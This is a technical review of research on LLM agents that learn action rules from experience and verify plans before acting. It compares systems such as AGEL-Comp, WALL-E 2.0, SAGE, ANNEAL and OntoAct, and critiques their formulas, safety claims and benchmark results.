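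new belief = max(0, 0.8 × old belief + 0.2 × a − 0.14 × b)

where a is 1 if the LLM proposes the statement again and b is 1 if it proposes the opposite; otherwise they are 0. The paper prints min instead of max, which must be a misprint because no belief could then rise above zero. The factor of 0.8 makes old proposals count for less over time:

| Rounds | Belief if the LLM stops proposing the statement | Belief if the LLM proposes the opposite each time |
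|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0 |

One misleading failure therefore can't remove a well-supported precondition, and a mistaken precondition fades unless the LLM keeps proposing it. However, the beliefs are based on the LLM's proposals rather than on direct counts of outcomes. If the LLM misreads the evidence the same way every time, the false statement keeps a belief of 1. A true statement can also fade if the LLM leaves it out of several proposals.

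In three tasks with real blocks, PSALM-V learned all the preconditions and effects correctly after an average of 9.3 steps, even though the robot sometimes mishandled a block. In ALFRED, the three-dimensional household simulator behind ALFWorld, it completed 74% of tasks, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 planning without learned rules. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of removing several other components but not the fading, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

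### Clauses that AGEL-Comp can't take back

AGEL-Comp's learning algorithm changes the rule base in only one way:

new rule base = old rule base ∪ new clauses

Shahid and Rothe say that the rule base's modular structure makes targeted revision easier, but their algorithm has no step that deletes or rewrites a clause. Suppose the agent wrongly learns that sheep cause damage and later stands beside one unharmed. This surprise triggers learning, but adding another Horn clause can't cancel the conclusion that sheep cause damage.

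AGEL-Comp periodically trains the neural network in its verifier on questions that the newly learned clauses can answer, which may make a false clause harder to withdraw. If one of those clauses is false, the training teaches the verifier to give high scores to the false conclusion. To withdraw the clause, AGEL-Comp would need a way to delete it and then retrain the verifier without it.

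## Checking plans against the rules before acting

A repaired rule changes an agent's behaviour only if something applies it to the next plan, which is what a verifier does. Verifiers differ in how far ahead they check and in how they handle a relevant fact that the agent lacks. Most test whether an action will work, but few test whether it will do damage.

### Proposing again until an action passes

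WALL-E 2.0 runs the following loop before every action:

1. The LLM proposes an action, based on the current observation and any feedback on its earlier proposals.
2. The LLM, now serving as the world model, predicts whether the action will succeed.
3. The learned Python functions check the action and override the prediction where they disagree with it.
4. If the verdict is success, the agent acts. Otherwise the function's feedback and suggestion go to the LLM, which proposes again.

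After feedback that crafting needs a nearby table, for example, the LLM will probably propose walking to one.

The loop ends after a fixed number of proposals. In Zhou and colleagues' published algorithm, it then outputs the latest proposal, and the agent carries it out even if the check has just rejected it. How often this happens depends on how the LLM responds to feedback. If each of five proposals independently had a 30% chance of breaking a rule, all five would fail the check about 0.2% of the time. If the LLM proposed a forbidden action 90% of the time, all five would fail in 59% of cases.

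This fallback makes sense in a game, because the rule may be wrong, a failed command uses up only one step, and an agent that could never override its rules might stop moving. Where a rejected action could injure someone or lose money, the agent should wait or ask a person instead. OntoAct uses the same fallback after two proposals in the factory game and after five in Mars and ALFWorld.

### Looking several steps ahead

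WALL-E checks one action against the current state. Checking a whole plan takes more work because each step changes the state in which the next step is taken.

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a household planner that does this with about 250 lines of ordinary code and no LLM calls. The program keeps a short record of where the agent is, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on. For each step it tests the preconditions, and if they hold, it applies the step's effects to the record before moving to the next step. Here is a simplified example:

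```
step                record before the step        verdict
move to counter     (empty)                       allowed
find apple          at counter                    allowed
pick up apple       at counter, apple found       allowed
place in fridge     at counter, holding apple     blocked: wrong place
```

The check stops at the first violation and gives the reason. The LLM then rewrites the remaining steps of the sub-goal where the violation occurred and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. Checking a plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds.

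Bui and colleagues tested four planners with and without the check, using four LLMs and 38 tasks in simulated rooms. The check blocked 206 actions. They measured its benefit by the share of steps that the simulator accepted, which is a fair test because the checking program has no access to the simulator's decisions. That share rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that writes its whole plan in one go, 8.1 points for one that reasons step by step first, 4.1 points for one that divides the task into sub-goals, and 1.6 points for SAGE, which already checks its plans while writing them. Only the 10.7-point gain was statistically significant.

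More accepted steps don't necessarily mean more finished tasks, because a plan can satisfy every precondition and still put the wrong object in the fridge. On a separate household benchmark with its own scoring, the check raised the share of executable plans by under four points for the two smaller LLMs and lowered it by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter LLM. It left the correctness of the plans unchanged.

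SAGE's planning algorithm has a gap like WALL-E's. After the last permitted revision, it adds the new steps to the plan without checking them again. A second check just before each action could still catch a mistake in those steps.

ANNEAL looks three operators ahead, but only when it estimates that the chance of a violation exceeds 20% and it has enough of its time budget left. The check has three possible results:

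- **Allow:** all three operators' preconditions hold.
- **Repair:** a precondition fails, but the agent can substitute a trusted operator or apply a small stored fix, with at most two substitutions.
- **Block:** a precondition fails and no such fix is available.

The formula in Hakim and colleagues' paper tests every operator in a plan against the starting state, without applying the effects of earlier operators. It therefore finds a fault in the sound plan "pick up the key, unlock the door, open the door", because the agent doesn't hold the key at the start. It also allows plans that will fail, such as booking a flight and then a hotel from a budget that covers either one but not both, because both preconditions hold at the start. SAGE's method handles both cases correctly, provided that its rules include the effects on keys and budgets.

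Removing ANNEAL's check on plans did not change the success rate on either set of travel tasks. On online orders, success rose from 94.7% to 98.7% without the check, a difference of about three tasks out of 75 that could be chance. After a failed booking in these tests, the agent can usually repair the plan and try again, so checking first helps little. The check would matter more if mistakes had serious consequences. However, the check as printed in the paper covers only preconditions, while ANNEAL's rules about prohibited and obligatory actions apply to changes to its operators.

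### Conditions that nobody has checked

A verifier often lacks a fact it needs. In OntoAct, a false condition blocks any action, while an unknown condition blocks only actions that need a confirmed explanation, such as repairs.

In the earlier factory example, the agent suspects that a machine has stopped because its storage unit has run out. That explanation requires zero stock and no incoming material:

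| Stock | Incoming material | Explanation | May the agent refill the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not inspected | Open | No, inspect first |
| 0 | None | Confirmed | Yes |
| 0 | Arriving | Refuted | No |
| 5 | Not inspected | Refuted | No |

The verifier tests both conditions again when the LLM proposes the repair, because a reading may have become uncertain since the last confirmation. It also checks that the repair matches the explanation. For example, a confirmed shortage in one unit justifies refilling that unit, but not replacing it or refilling a different one.

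A confirmed explanation agrees with the readings but may still be wrong. In the medium-sized factories, only 29 of the 114 replacements that OntoAct carried out hit the faulty unit, compared with 24 of 426 for IfR, which has no verifier. OntoAct's refutations were much more reliable than its confirmations. The verifier reported to the LLM 139 times that the evidence contradicted a proposed repair, and 137 of those repairs targeted the wrong unit.

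Lee and colleagues also examined what happens when an agent proposes an action that breaks a rule it has already learned correctly. From the altered worlds of Mars, they selected requirements for materials that both OntoAct and IfR had learned correctly, such as the materials needed to build a table. Each agent played 35 episodes.

| | OntoAct | IfR |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions covered by these rules | 245 | 107 |
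| Proposals that broke a rule | 70 | 20 |
| Violations stopped before execution | 70 | 0 |

All 20 of IfR's rule-breaking actions failed, and each used up a step. OntoAct's LLM proposed such actions more often than IfR's did, so OntoAct's better result is due to the program that checked the proposals. Of the 70 actions that replaced rejected ones, 54 worked.

Nineteen of IfR's 20 violations were later steps of an existing plan, which the agent carried out without calling the LLM again. These violations don't show that LLMs ignore written rules, because the LLM had no chance to apply the rule to the materials that were left by then. A program that rechecks every step against the current inventory avoids this problem, and perhaps a fresh LLM call at every step would avoid much of it too.

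The perfect record also covers only the rules that OntoAct had. It issued 781 crafting and placing commands, and 363 of them broke a real requirement for materials. All 363 were among the 622 commands for which the agent had no explicit rule about materials.

### Deciding what to observe

OntoAct lists the unresolved conditions for the LLM and leaves it to choose what to inspect. Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, replaces that choice with a fixed procedure. The agent starts with several candidate plans, each with a list of its preconditions, and keeps observed facts apart from predicted ones. For each precondition with no known or predicted value, a model based on an LLM estimates the probability μ that it holds and how uncertain that estimate is. The agent then does one of two things:

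- If μ is close to 0.5 or the uncertainty is high, it goes and looks. The answer becomes a fact, and the agent drops any plan that assumed otherwise.
- If the prediction is clear and confident, it records a belief without looking, and drops any plan that disagrees with the belief.

Suppose one plan assumes that the mug is in cabinet 3 and another assumes that it is in the sink. If μ = 0.55 for the cabinet, the agent opens it to check. If μ = 0.03 with low uncertainty, the agent drops the first plan without going to the cabinet. Looking uses up steps and may change the environment, as opening a cabinet does.

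Before the agent commits to a plan, a verifier tests the plan's preconditions against observed facts and what follows from them, not against the agent's beliefs. A wrong belief therefore can't make a bad plan pass, though it can make the agent discard a good one.

In the algorithm as printed, once the agent has recorded a belief about a precondition, it treats the question as resolved and never looks. If the surviving plan depends on that precondition, the verifier will reject the plan for lack of an observation, unless the precondition follows from something else the agent has seen. A confident and correct prediction that the mug is in the sink could therefore make the right plan fail the check, and the agent would have to plan again or look at the sink.

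Qu proves a lower bound on the reliability of a plan that passes:

P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p)

The sum runs over every fact p that the agent observed after the start, and ε(p) is the largest chance that the observation is wrong. With five observations and an error rate of at most 2% each, a plan that passes is feasible at least 90% of the time. The bound has no term for errors in the beliefs.

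The proof assumes that the initial facts are correct and that the verifier never approves an infeasible plan when its facts are right. It depends mostly on the second assumption, because an LLM writes the preconditions for each plan. If the LLM omits the precondition that the microwave must be open, the verifier won't check it. Qu suggests tightening or disabling the verifier's inference rules when experience contradicts them, which implies that the assumption may fail in practice.

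The verifier helped in ALFWorld. Without it, the failure rate rose from 2% to 9% and the agent had to replan about twice as often. Without the procedure for deciding when to look, the failure rate was 4%.

### AGEL-Comp's proofs

AGEL-Comp uses a neural theorem prover, which works backwards from the statement to prove. To prove `can_open(door1)`, it finds a clause with that conclusion, then tries to prove the clause's conditions in the same way until it reaches known facts. An ordinary prover requires symbols to match exactly, but this one also accepts partial matches between similar symbols. It returns a score for the proof along with its steps, and the agent turns those steps into actions.

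In the usual design of such provers, a proof scores no higher than its weakest match. If `flame` matches `fire` at 0.9 and everything else matches exactly, the statement that flames cause damage scores 0.9. If `lantern` matches `fire` at 0.6, the same statement about lanterns scores 0.6. Someone has to choose the score at which the agent should treat an object as dangerous, and Shahid and Rothe don't state one.

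They nevertheless write that the prover gives a "provable guarantee" that a plan is valid with respect to the agent's learned world model. That model may be incomplete, so a valid plan can still fail. When the agent first walked up to the fire, its plan was consistent with a world model that contained nothing about fire. An exact prover could at least guarantee that a conclusion follows from the rules. A prover that uses soft matching can't guarantee even this, because a high score may rest on a resemblance between two symbols.

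The prover's training adds another problem because it raises the scores of facts known to be true and lowers the scores of facts that are false or unknown. If nobody has told the agent that thorns hurt, training may push the score for `causes_damage(thorns)` towards zero, just as it would if thorns were harmless.

Shahid and Rothe tested a version of the agent that kept the verifier but couldn't learn new rules. It did barely better than an agent with no verifier, and it kept repeating plans that they describe as "logically valid" but factually incorrect.

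Their own fire example doesn't quite work either. The paper says that the prover derives `causes_damage(agent)` after the burn, but the learned clauses prove only `causes_damage(fire)`. Soft matching might supply a weak proof by treating the agent as similar to a fire, which would be the right answer for a bad reason. A clause that fits the case has to connect the victim, the action and the danger:

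```
loses_health(A) :- approaches(A, X), is_harmful(X).
```

The plan supplies `approaches(agent, fire)`, and the prover can then conclude that the agent will lose health.

A successful proof of harm still gets a high score, whereas the paper says that the plan gets a score near zero. Some further step has to convert the high score into a low one, for example by subtracting the harm's score from 1, but the paper doesn't describe it. Elsewhere, the paper says that the prover tries to prove the plan's sub-goals, in which case a high score counts in the plan's favor.

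The difference affects what an agent does when it has few rules. It will reject nearly every plan if it must prove that the plan will succeed, but approve nearly every plan if it rejects only those it can prove harmful. In the coin story, the agent approves the walk to the fire because no rule counts against it, which fits the second reading.

### When a plan counts as safe

An action can work and still do harm:

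| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The action works** | Picking up a cup | Walking up to a fire; charging a customer twice |
| **The action fails** | Trying a locked door | Driving a robot's arm into a closed drawer |

A precondition check can catch the cases in the bottom row, but it lets through everything in the top row, including the fire and the double charge. WALL-E, ANNEAL and SAGE all run such checks. Bui and colleagues call the actions that SAGE blocks "unsafe", but their examples are picking up an object before locating it and putting something into a closed container. In the simulator these actions just fail, though on a real robot they could break things. OntoAct also mostly tests whether actions will work, but in Mars it checks a path for deadly ground before exploring it. Of all these checks, only AGEL-Comp's prover is meant to reject plans for predicted damage in general.

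To conclude that a plan is safe, an agent would need all of the following:

- **A statement of what counts as harm.** An agent that tracks only its own health will happily trample a farmer's fence.
- **Complete rules about harm.** They must cover every way in which the plan could cause it, including delayed effects and combinations of harmless steps.
- **Correct facts.** A perfect rule about fire is useless if the agent doesn't see the fire.
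- **Sound inference.** The verifier must draw only conclusions that follow from the rules and facts.

A verifier that approves plans when it finds no proof of harm needs both sound inference and a search thorough enough to find a proof whenever one exists. A prover that stops after a few steps will miss a danger that takes ten steps to derive.

One gap is enough to invalidate the conclusion. In the coin story, the agent perceives the fire correctly and loss of health clearly counts as harm, but the rule linking the two is missing. Qu's bound accounts for wrong observations but assumes everything else is correct. It also concerns whether a plan is feasible, so it would cover harm only if the goal itself ruled harm out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier is "not a safety guarantee".

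### Allowing only what has worked before

Complete rules about harm are the hardest item on that list for an agent that learns from its accidents, because its rules cover only accidents it has already had. Most of the verifiers above allow any action that no rule forbids, including harmful actions the rules don't yet cover. Lee and colleagues give an example from their version of WALL-E in the factory game. The LLM correctly predicted that replacing a certain unit would fail to fix the fault. None of the code rules flagged a problem with the replacement, the LLM changed its prediction to success, and the agent replaced the wrong unit.

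The opposite default is to forbid any action unless the agent has a positive reason to allow it. OntoAct's 622 commands without a rule about materials roughly illustrate the tradeoff. Blocking them all would have prevented the 363 violations, but also blocked the other 259 commands, which met their requirements for materials.

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, found a less crude version of this default. Their method, which later became known as safe action model learning, uses records of successful actions. For each action it does the following:

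1. Collect every recorded success of the action.
2. Take as preconditions all facts that had the same value, true or false, before every one of those successes.
3. Take as effects all facts that the action changed in at least one of them.
4. If the action has no recorded success, leave it out.

An ordinary planner then uses the result. Suppose that unlocking a door really requires only holding the key and being at the door, and the agent has three successes on record:

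| Success | Holding key | At door | Lamp on | Carrying coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

After the first success, the agent will unlock a door only with the key in its hand, the lamp on and a coin in its pocket. The second success removes the coin from the list of preconditions, and the third removes the lamp. The key and the location stay on the list however many successes follow. The method is safe because a real precondition holds before every success, so step 2 can never remove it, though the learned list may still include unnecessary conditions.

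The predicted effects are right too. Suppose an action switches on a light, but the light was already on before every recorded success. The agent never sees the light change, so it doesn't list "light on" as an effect. But it does learn "light on" as a precondition, so it will take the action only when the light is already on, and its prediction will still be correct.

Stern and Juba guarantee that any plan found with the learned model will run without failing and reach its goal, but not that the planner will find a plan. If later tasks resemble the recorded ones, the planner will probably solve most of the solvable tasks once it has enough records. The number of records needed grows roughly with the number of actions times the number of facts.

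Common facts drop out of the preconditions quickly, but rare ones take much longer. If a lamp is on half the time, independently of everything else, the chance that it was on in all ten of the first ten successes, or off in all ten, and so still looks necessary, is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. A fact that holds 1% of the time has probably never held during ten successes (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%), so the agent will refuse to act whenever it does hold. With 20 independent facts like that, at least one holds about 18% of the time, so a new agent would often refuse for no good reason.

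The guarantee holds only if the records describe each state completely and correctly, in a vocabulary that includes every real precondition. Each action must also always have the same effects, and its preconditions must be a list of facts that all have to hold. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) presents a method that learns one rule for opening any door instead of a separate rule for each. Further papers by Juba, Stern and their co-authors extend the approach to random outcomes, to numerical quantities such as fuel, and to states that the agent sees only in part.

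Bui and colleagues also learn preconditions from records, using failures as well as successes. Their program recovered 14 of SAGE's 16 hand-written rules in the original simulator and 13 in unfamiliar houses. It is designed to find the true preconditions, so it could drop one by mistake, which Stern and Juba's method can't do if its assumptions hold.

An agent using Stern and Juba's original method would avoid the fire in the coin story without having to be burned first, because it would have no recorded success of `approach(fire)`. The version with general rules is less certain to avoid the burn. If everything the agent has approached so far was cold, "not hot" is among its preconditions for approaching anything, so it won't approach the fire. But if its vocabulary has no word for heat or anything else that distinguishes fires from other objects, it may walk into the fire.

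A plan counts as "safe" here if it runs and reaches its goal, so someone still has to define harm. If the records count a painful walk to a fire as a success, the agent will learn that it may approach fires. If the records include health, the agent will also learn that approaching fires lowers its health, but the planner will avoid them only if its goal includes staying healthy.

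## Measured gains over agents that plan with an LLM alone

A verifier takes effort to build and sometimes blocks an action that would have worked, so it is worth having only if an agent using it does better overall than an LLM planning alone. AGEL-Comp, WALL-E 2.0, NeSyC and ANNEAL beat ReAct in at least some of their developers' own experiments. The size of the gain depends heavily on how much the LLM-only agent can remember.

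### AGEL-Comp in Retro Quest

Shahid and Rothe registered the protocol publicly before the experiments, which makes it harder to adjust the measures after seeing the results. They gave each agent ten quests in one continuous session and repeated the session with three random seeds. The later quests are harder and include ambiguous situations.

The AGEL-Comp experiments compared four agents. The baseline is a ReAct-style agent with no lasting world model. The full AGEL-Comp learns rules and checks plans against them. One reduced version learns rules but carries out whatever the LLM proposes, and the other has a verifier but can't add to its starting rules. Each agent ran with four LLMs that accept images, and each percentage below for a single LLM is based on 30 quest attempts.

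| | Baseline | Verifier, no rule learning | Rule learning, no verifier | Full AGEL-Comp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, GPT-4o | 87% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Completed, DeepSeek-VL 7B | 67% | 70% | 87% | 100% |
| Completed, LLaVA 1.6 | 63% | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Completed, average | 75% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| Completed on the first try, average | 3.3% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 60% |

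An agent can retry a failed quest, so the completion rate doesn't reflect most of its mistakes, and first-try success is more informative. The baseline eventually completed 90 of its 120 quests but only 4 on the first try, while AGEL-Comp completed 72 on the first try.

With GPT-4o, AGEL-Comp also averaged 25 interactions and 36 seconds, about a sixth of the baseline's 147 interactions and a tenth of its 348 seconds. Shahid and Rothe attribute the saving to fewer iterations of the agent's loop, but the number of iterations fell only from 18.9 to 11.4. Each iteration must also have been much shorter, which they don't explain.

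### Why AGEL-Comp needs both parts

The verifier alone raised average first-try success by 5 points, and rule learning alone raised it by about 19 points. The full agent reached 60%, compared with about 28% if the two gains had only added together.

The verifier and rule learning depend on each other. A verifier that can't gain new rules keeps approving the same bad plan. If the agent learns rules but has no verifier, it relies on the LLM to apply them, and the LLM may propose the bad plan anyway. Only the full agent can learn about fire in one quest and reject a plan to walk into fire in the next, which is how it can succeed at a new quest on its first try.

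The comparison may overstate the value of checking, because removing the verifier may also have made the agent worse at learning. AGEL-Comp normally detects a surprise by comparing the game's feedback with the verifier's prediction. Without a verifier, something else has to trigger learning, and Shahid and Rothe don't describe what.

### How much weight the Retro Quest results can bear

Chance can't explain the gap in first-try success, but the gap in completed quests is less certain for the stronger LLMs. With GPT-4o, AGEL-Comp succeeded in all 30 attempts and the baseline in 26. If the two agents were equally good, all four failures would still be the baseline's about 6% of the time. The 30 attempts are also three passes through the same ten quests, so they provide less evidence than 30 different quests would. Shahid and Rothe built the game to test the ability they designed AGEL-Comp to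 have, and ten quests are a small sample of what an agent might face.

The paper reports that the baseline's success rate fell to 0% on the "Hard" and "Very Hard" quests, which conflicts with the paper's own totals. Even if there were only one quest at each of these levels, the baseline could not have exceeded 80% overall, yet it reached 87% with GPT-4o and 83% with Gemini. The 0% may refer to first-try success.

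The tested program also seems to differ from the published algorithm, which only adds clauses. Shahid and Rothe plot the growth of the rule base and note that the number of retracted rules is above zero. The program could apparently retract rules, but the paper doesn't explain how the program chose which ones to retract.

The four LLMs date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The advantage in completed quests was 37 points with LLaVA and 13 with GPT-4o, so a better LLM leaves less room for improvement on that measure. However, the advantage in first-try success was larger with GPT-4o (60 points) than with LLaVA (50 points).

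The experiment's most serious weakness is that the baseline has no lasting memory. By the eighth quest, AGEL-Comp can use what it learned in the first seven, so some of its lead must come from having any memory at all. A baseline with Reflexion's notes or IfR's written rules would have helped separate the value of memory from the value of clauses and proofs, but the experiment included neither.

### WALL-E 2.0 in Mars

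Zhou and colleagues compared WALL-E 2.0 with stronger competitors, including IfR, which also learns general rules but keeps them as text. WALL-E 2.0 used GPT-4 and learned over five episodes, and its results are averages of nine trials in each world. The results for ReAct, Reflexion and IfR come from earlier work, so differences in set-up may explain part of any gap.

The table gives average rewards. It includes DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that trains a neural network as its world model.

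| What differs from the ordinary game | ReAct | IfR | WALL-E 2.0 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| Task dependencies | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 4.8 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Survival and task dependencies | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
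| All three | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Average of the seven altered worlds | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

WALL-E 2.0's average is 1.2 points above IfR's, but most of that lead comes from the world with altered survival settings. Without that world, the averages are 5.5 for WALL-E 2.0 and 5.1 for IfR. Results in the altered world also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Zhou and colleagues explain that cows there shoot arrows, so the agent does badly when it starts near a large herd.

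IfR beat WALL-E 2.0 in all three worlds with two kinds of change, though by only 0.1 in one of them. In the world with altered terrain and survival settings, even ReAct beat WALL-E 2.0. With all three kinds of change, WALL-E 2.0 beat both, but its lead over ReAct was small compared with the variation between trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules suit specific mechanics and can't fully capture more complex ones. The original WALL-E, which had code rules but no graphs, averaged 5.1, so checking actions against rules was not enough on its own to beat IfR.

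WALL-E 2.0 compares better with IfR on the other Mars measure, the score that favours hard achievements. It averages 15.2% over the seven altered worlds, against 6.6% for IfR. Without the survival world, it still has a clear lead, at 9.3% to 5.9%.

Zhou and colleagues describe the gains in Mars as 16.1% to 51.6% of "success rate" in the abstract of their paper's NeurIPS 2025 version, but Mars has no overall success rate. In the body of the earlier version, they present the same range as relative gains in reward.

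### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the check

Zhou and colleagues also varied where the agent uses what it has learned:

| Set-up | Average reward |
|---|---|
| LLM acts alone | 3.6 |
| A second use of the LLM predicts whether each action will succeed | 3.8 |
| Learned knowledge goes into the acting LLM's prompt | 5.5 |
| Learned knowledge corrects the predictions | 6.7 |
| Learned knowledge does both | 6.3 |

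Having the LLM check its own actions barely helps, presumably because the same false beliefs affect both the actions it proposes and the outcomes it predicts. Compared with the LLM acting alone, putting the learned knowledge in the prompt raises the reward by 1.9 points, and using it to correct the predictions raises the reward by 3.1. An agent with the knowledge in its prompt can therefore get about three-fifths of the benefit without any check. Its reward of 5.5 equals IfR's average, as one might expect, since both agents apply learned rules through a prompt.

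Zhou and colleagues tested whether the agent played better as its predictions improved. They had the LLM predict the outcomes of recorded actions without any learned knowledge and collected its mistakes. After each learning episode, they measured the share of these mistakes that the learned knowledge corrected. This share rose from 0% to 92.3% over five episodes, while the average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. An agent that stored successful plans as examples, instead of learning rules, improved only from 3.6 to 4.5. The results are consistent with better predictions leading to better actions, but more experience could improve both without one causing the other.

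### 5,600 steps against a million

DreamerV3 earned a higher average reward than WALL-E 2.0, but it trained for a million steps in the environment, about 180 times as many as the 5,600 that WALL-E 2.0 used. Needing fewer steps matters a lot for a robot, where each step takes time and may break something, but much less in a fast simulation.

The step count doesn't include what GPT-4 had already learned from text. WALL-E 2.0 starts with a rough idea of how mining and crafting work, whereas DreamerV3 has to learn everything from the game. This head start helps less when the game contradicts common sense. WALL-E 2.0 beat DreamerV3 when only the terrain or only the survival settings changed, but when terrain, survival settings and task dependencies all changed, DreamerV3 earned 5.1 and WALL-E 2.0 earned 1.3. DreamerV3 also earned three times as much as WALL-E 2.0 when just the survival settings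 and task dependencies changed.

WALL-E 2.0 is therefore the better choice when experience is scarce and common sense is mostly right. The comparison doesn't show how DreamerV3 would do after only 5,600 steps, or whether WALL-E 2.0 would catch up if it had a million steps.

### Small gains in ALFWorld

In ALFWorld, WALL-E 2.0 used an older LLM, GPT-3.5-Instruct, and learned its rules on the training tasks. It completed 98% of the 134 test tasks after four rounds of learning. Zhou and colleagues report 74% for ReAct and 86% for Reflexion.

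RAFA, the strongest LLM-only agent in the comparison, completed 95% of the ALFWorld tasks, only about four tasks fewer than WALL-E 2.0, which completed 98%. RAFA has the LLM predict the results of possible actions and plan ahead, but it learns no rules. WALL-E 2.0 completed 95% with action rules alone and 88% with its graphs alone, so most of its success in ALFWorld doesn't depend on combining them.

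### NeSyC when the environment changes

Choi and colleagues tested NeSyC in ALFWorld, another household simulator called VirtualHome, simplified Minecraft tasks, and RLBench, which simulates a robot arm. Each environment had three settings. In the static setting, the rules and goals stayed the same. In the "low dynamic" setting, objects changed state unpredictably during a task. In the "high dynamic" setting, goals and the preconditions of actions could change too.

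The main LLM-only competitor was AutoGen, a framework in which several LLM agents work on a task by exchanging messages. Another competitor, CLMASP, plans with logical rules that experts wrote for the environment, and it can't revise them. All the agents used GPT-4o. Averaged over the four environments, they completed the following shares of tasks:

| Agent | Static | Low dynamic | High dynamic |
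|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 33% | 30% | 19% |
| AutoGen | 49% | 38% | 24% |
| CLMASP, fixed expert rules | 88% | 35% | 18% |
| NeSyC, rules it can revise | 86% | 83% | 79% |

NeSyC beat AutoGen by about 45 points on average. The comparison with CLMASP provides more direct evidence that repairing rules helps. CLMASP slightly outperformed NeSyC while the environment matched its rules. Once conditions changed, CLMASP fell to the level of the LLM-only agents, while NeSyC lost only a few points. The two systems also differ in other ways, including how they track the current state, so repair may not account for the whole gap.

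NeSyC was also less sensitive to bad data. In a separate ALFWorld test, Choi and colleagues mislabelled some recorded actions as possible or impossible and introduced comparable errors into the competitors' knowledge. NeSyC completed 90.9% of tasks with both the correct and the mislabelled records, while CLMASP fell from 97.0% to 69.7%.

The LLM-only agents look surprisingly weak in Choi and colleagues' tests. ReAct completed 36% of the static ALFWorld tasks there, but 74% in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Choi and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the instructions, which may have made the tasks harder.

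### Finishing a task and fixing the fault

Suppose an airline's booking service renames a field in its request form. An LLM-only agent sends the old form, reads the error message, corrects the field and books the flight. It makes the same mistake on every later booking but recovers each time, so its success rate is 100%. Success rate therefore doesn't measure how often a fault recurs, which is what ANNEAL mainly aims to reduce.

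Hakim and colleagues compared ANNEAL with ReAct and Reflexion on three sets of 25 office tasks, each with three seeds. On success rate alone, ANNEAL has no advantage over Reflexion:

| Tasks completed | ReAct | Reflexion | ANNEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Travel with random disruptions | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Online orders | 78.7% | 98.7% | 94.7% |

For online orders, Reflexion completed 74 of 75 tasks and ANNEAL completed 71.

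Further stress tests force the same fault to recur. In the travel version, a change to the flight-booking service causes errors in three early tasks. Three unrelated tasks follow, and then the fault returns in six more. The online-order version has eight early tasks and six later ones. In a third test, the later orders have the same fault as the early ones but use different wording. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent still ran into the fault. Each percentage covers 18 tasks, six for each of three seeds.

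| Stress test | ReAct | Reflexion | ANNEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Online orders | 83% | 72% | 0% |
| Online orders with new wording | 61% | 39% | 0% |

ANNEAL repaired the operator the first time it met the fault, and the repair lasted. Reflexion completed all the later flight bookings and 94% of the later orders in the second test, but it usually had to work around the fault again. Hakim and colleagues give the LLM-only agents' recurrence rate as 72% to 100%, which leaves out the lower rates in the test with new wording.

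### What the stress tests leave open

Hakim and colleagues injected these faults, which ANNEAL's permitted edits can fix. Once the agent updates the form it sends, the same fault can't return unless the service changes again. The tests show that a correct repair lasts, but they don't show how often an agent would correctly repair faults that arise naturally. The three seeds add little evidence because the injected faults follow the same schedule in each.

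Hakim and colleagues report that in an ordinary travel run, the repeat-failure rate (the share of failures that repeat an earlier error) was 76% for both ANNEAL and ReAct and 80% for Reflexion. ANNEAL recovered from many of these errors during the task without committing a repair, much as the LLM-only agents did. It also never found a lasting repair for one class of online-order failures, which occurred 14 times.

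The comparison with Reflexion is weaker evidence about memory than it appears. In the same travel run, Reflexion recovered from every error before the task ended, so it had no failed episodes to write about. Its memory stayed empty, which made it effectively a ReAct agent. LLM-Reflect, another competitor, keeps up to 20 notes across tasks, yet it still hit the flight-booking fault on every later task. But Hakim and colleagues write that all the systems share the same planner. If that planner sends the first request from an unchanged operator, no note could prevent the first error, however well the LLM understood it.

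### Repair matters more than checking in ANNEAL

Hakim and colleagues also removed parts of ANNEAL one at a time. When the agent couldn't learn repairs, its success rate on online orders fell from 94.7% to 68.0%, a loss of 20 tasks out of 75. The rate fell from 100% to 96% on ordinary travel tasks and didn't change on travel tasks with random disruptions. Removing the check before each action raised the success rate on online orders by 4 percentage points. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the check catches some violations the agent doesn't yet know how to repair. In that case, it may stop a task the agent would otherwise have completed.

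AGEL-Comp, by contrast, lost much of its first-try success without a verifier, probably because its LLM proposes the plan and a new clause has little effect unless the verifier enforces it. ANNEAL's planner builds plans directly from the operators, so a new precondition changes the next plan even if nothing checks that plan afterwards.

Checking without learning did badly in both systems. In a separate travel comparison, an agent with fixed operators completed 49.2% of tasks, and one that also checked preconditions completed 30%. These figures need some caution because neither percentage is possible with the 25 tasks that Hakim and colleagues describe.

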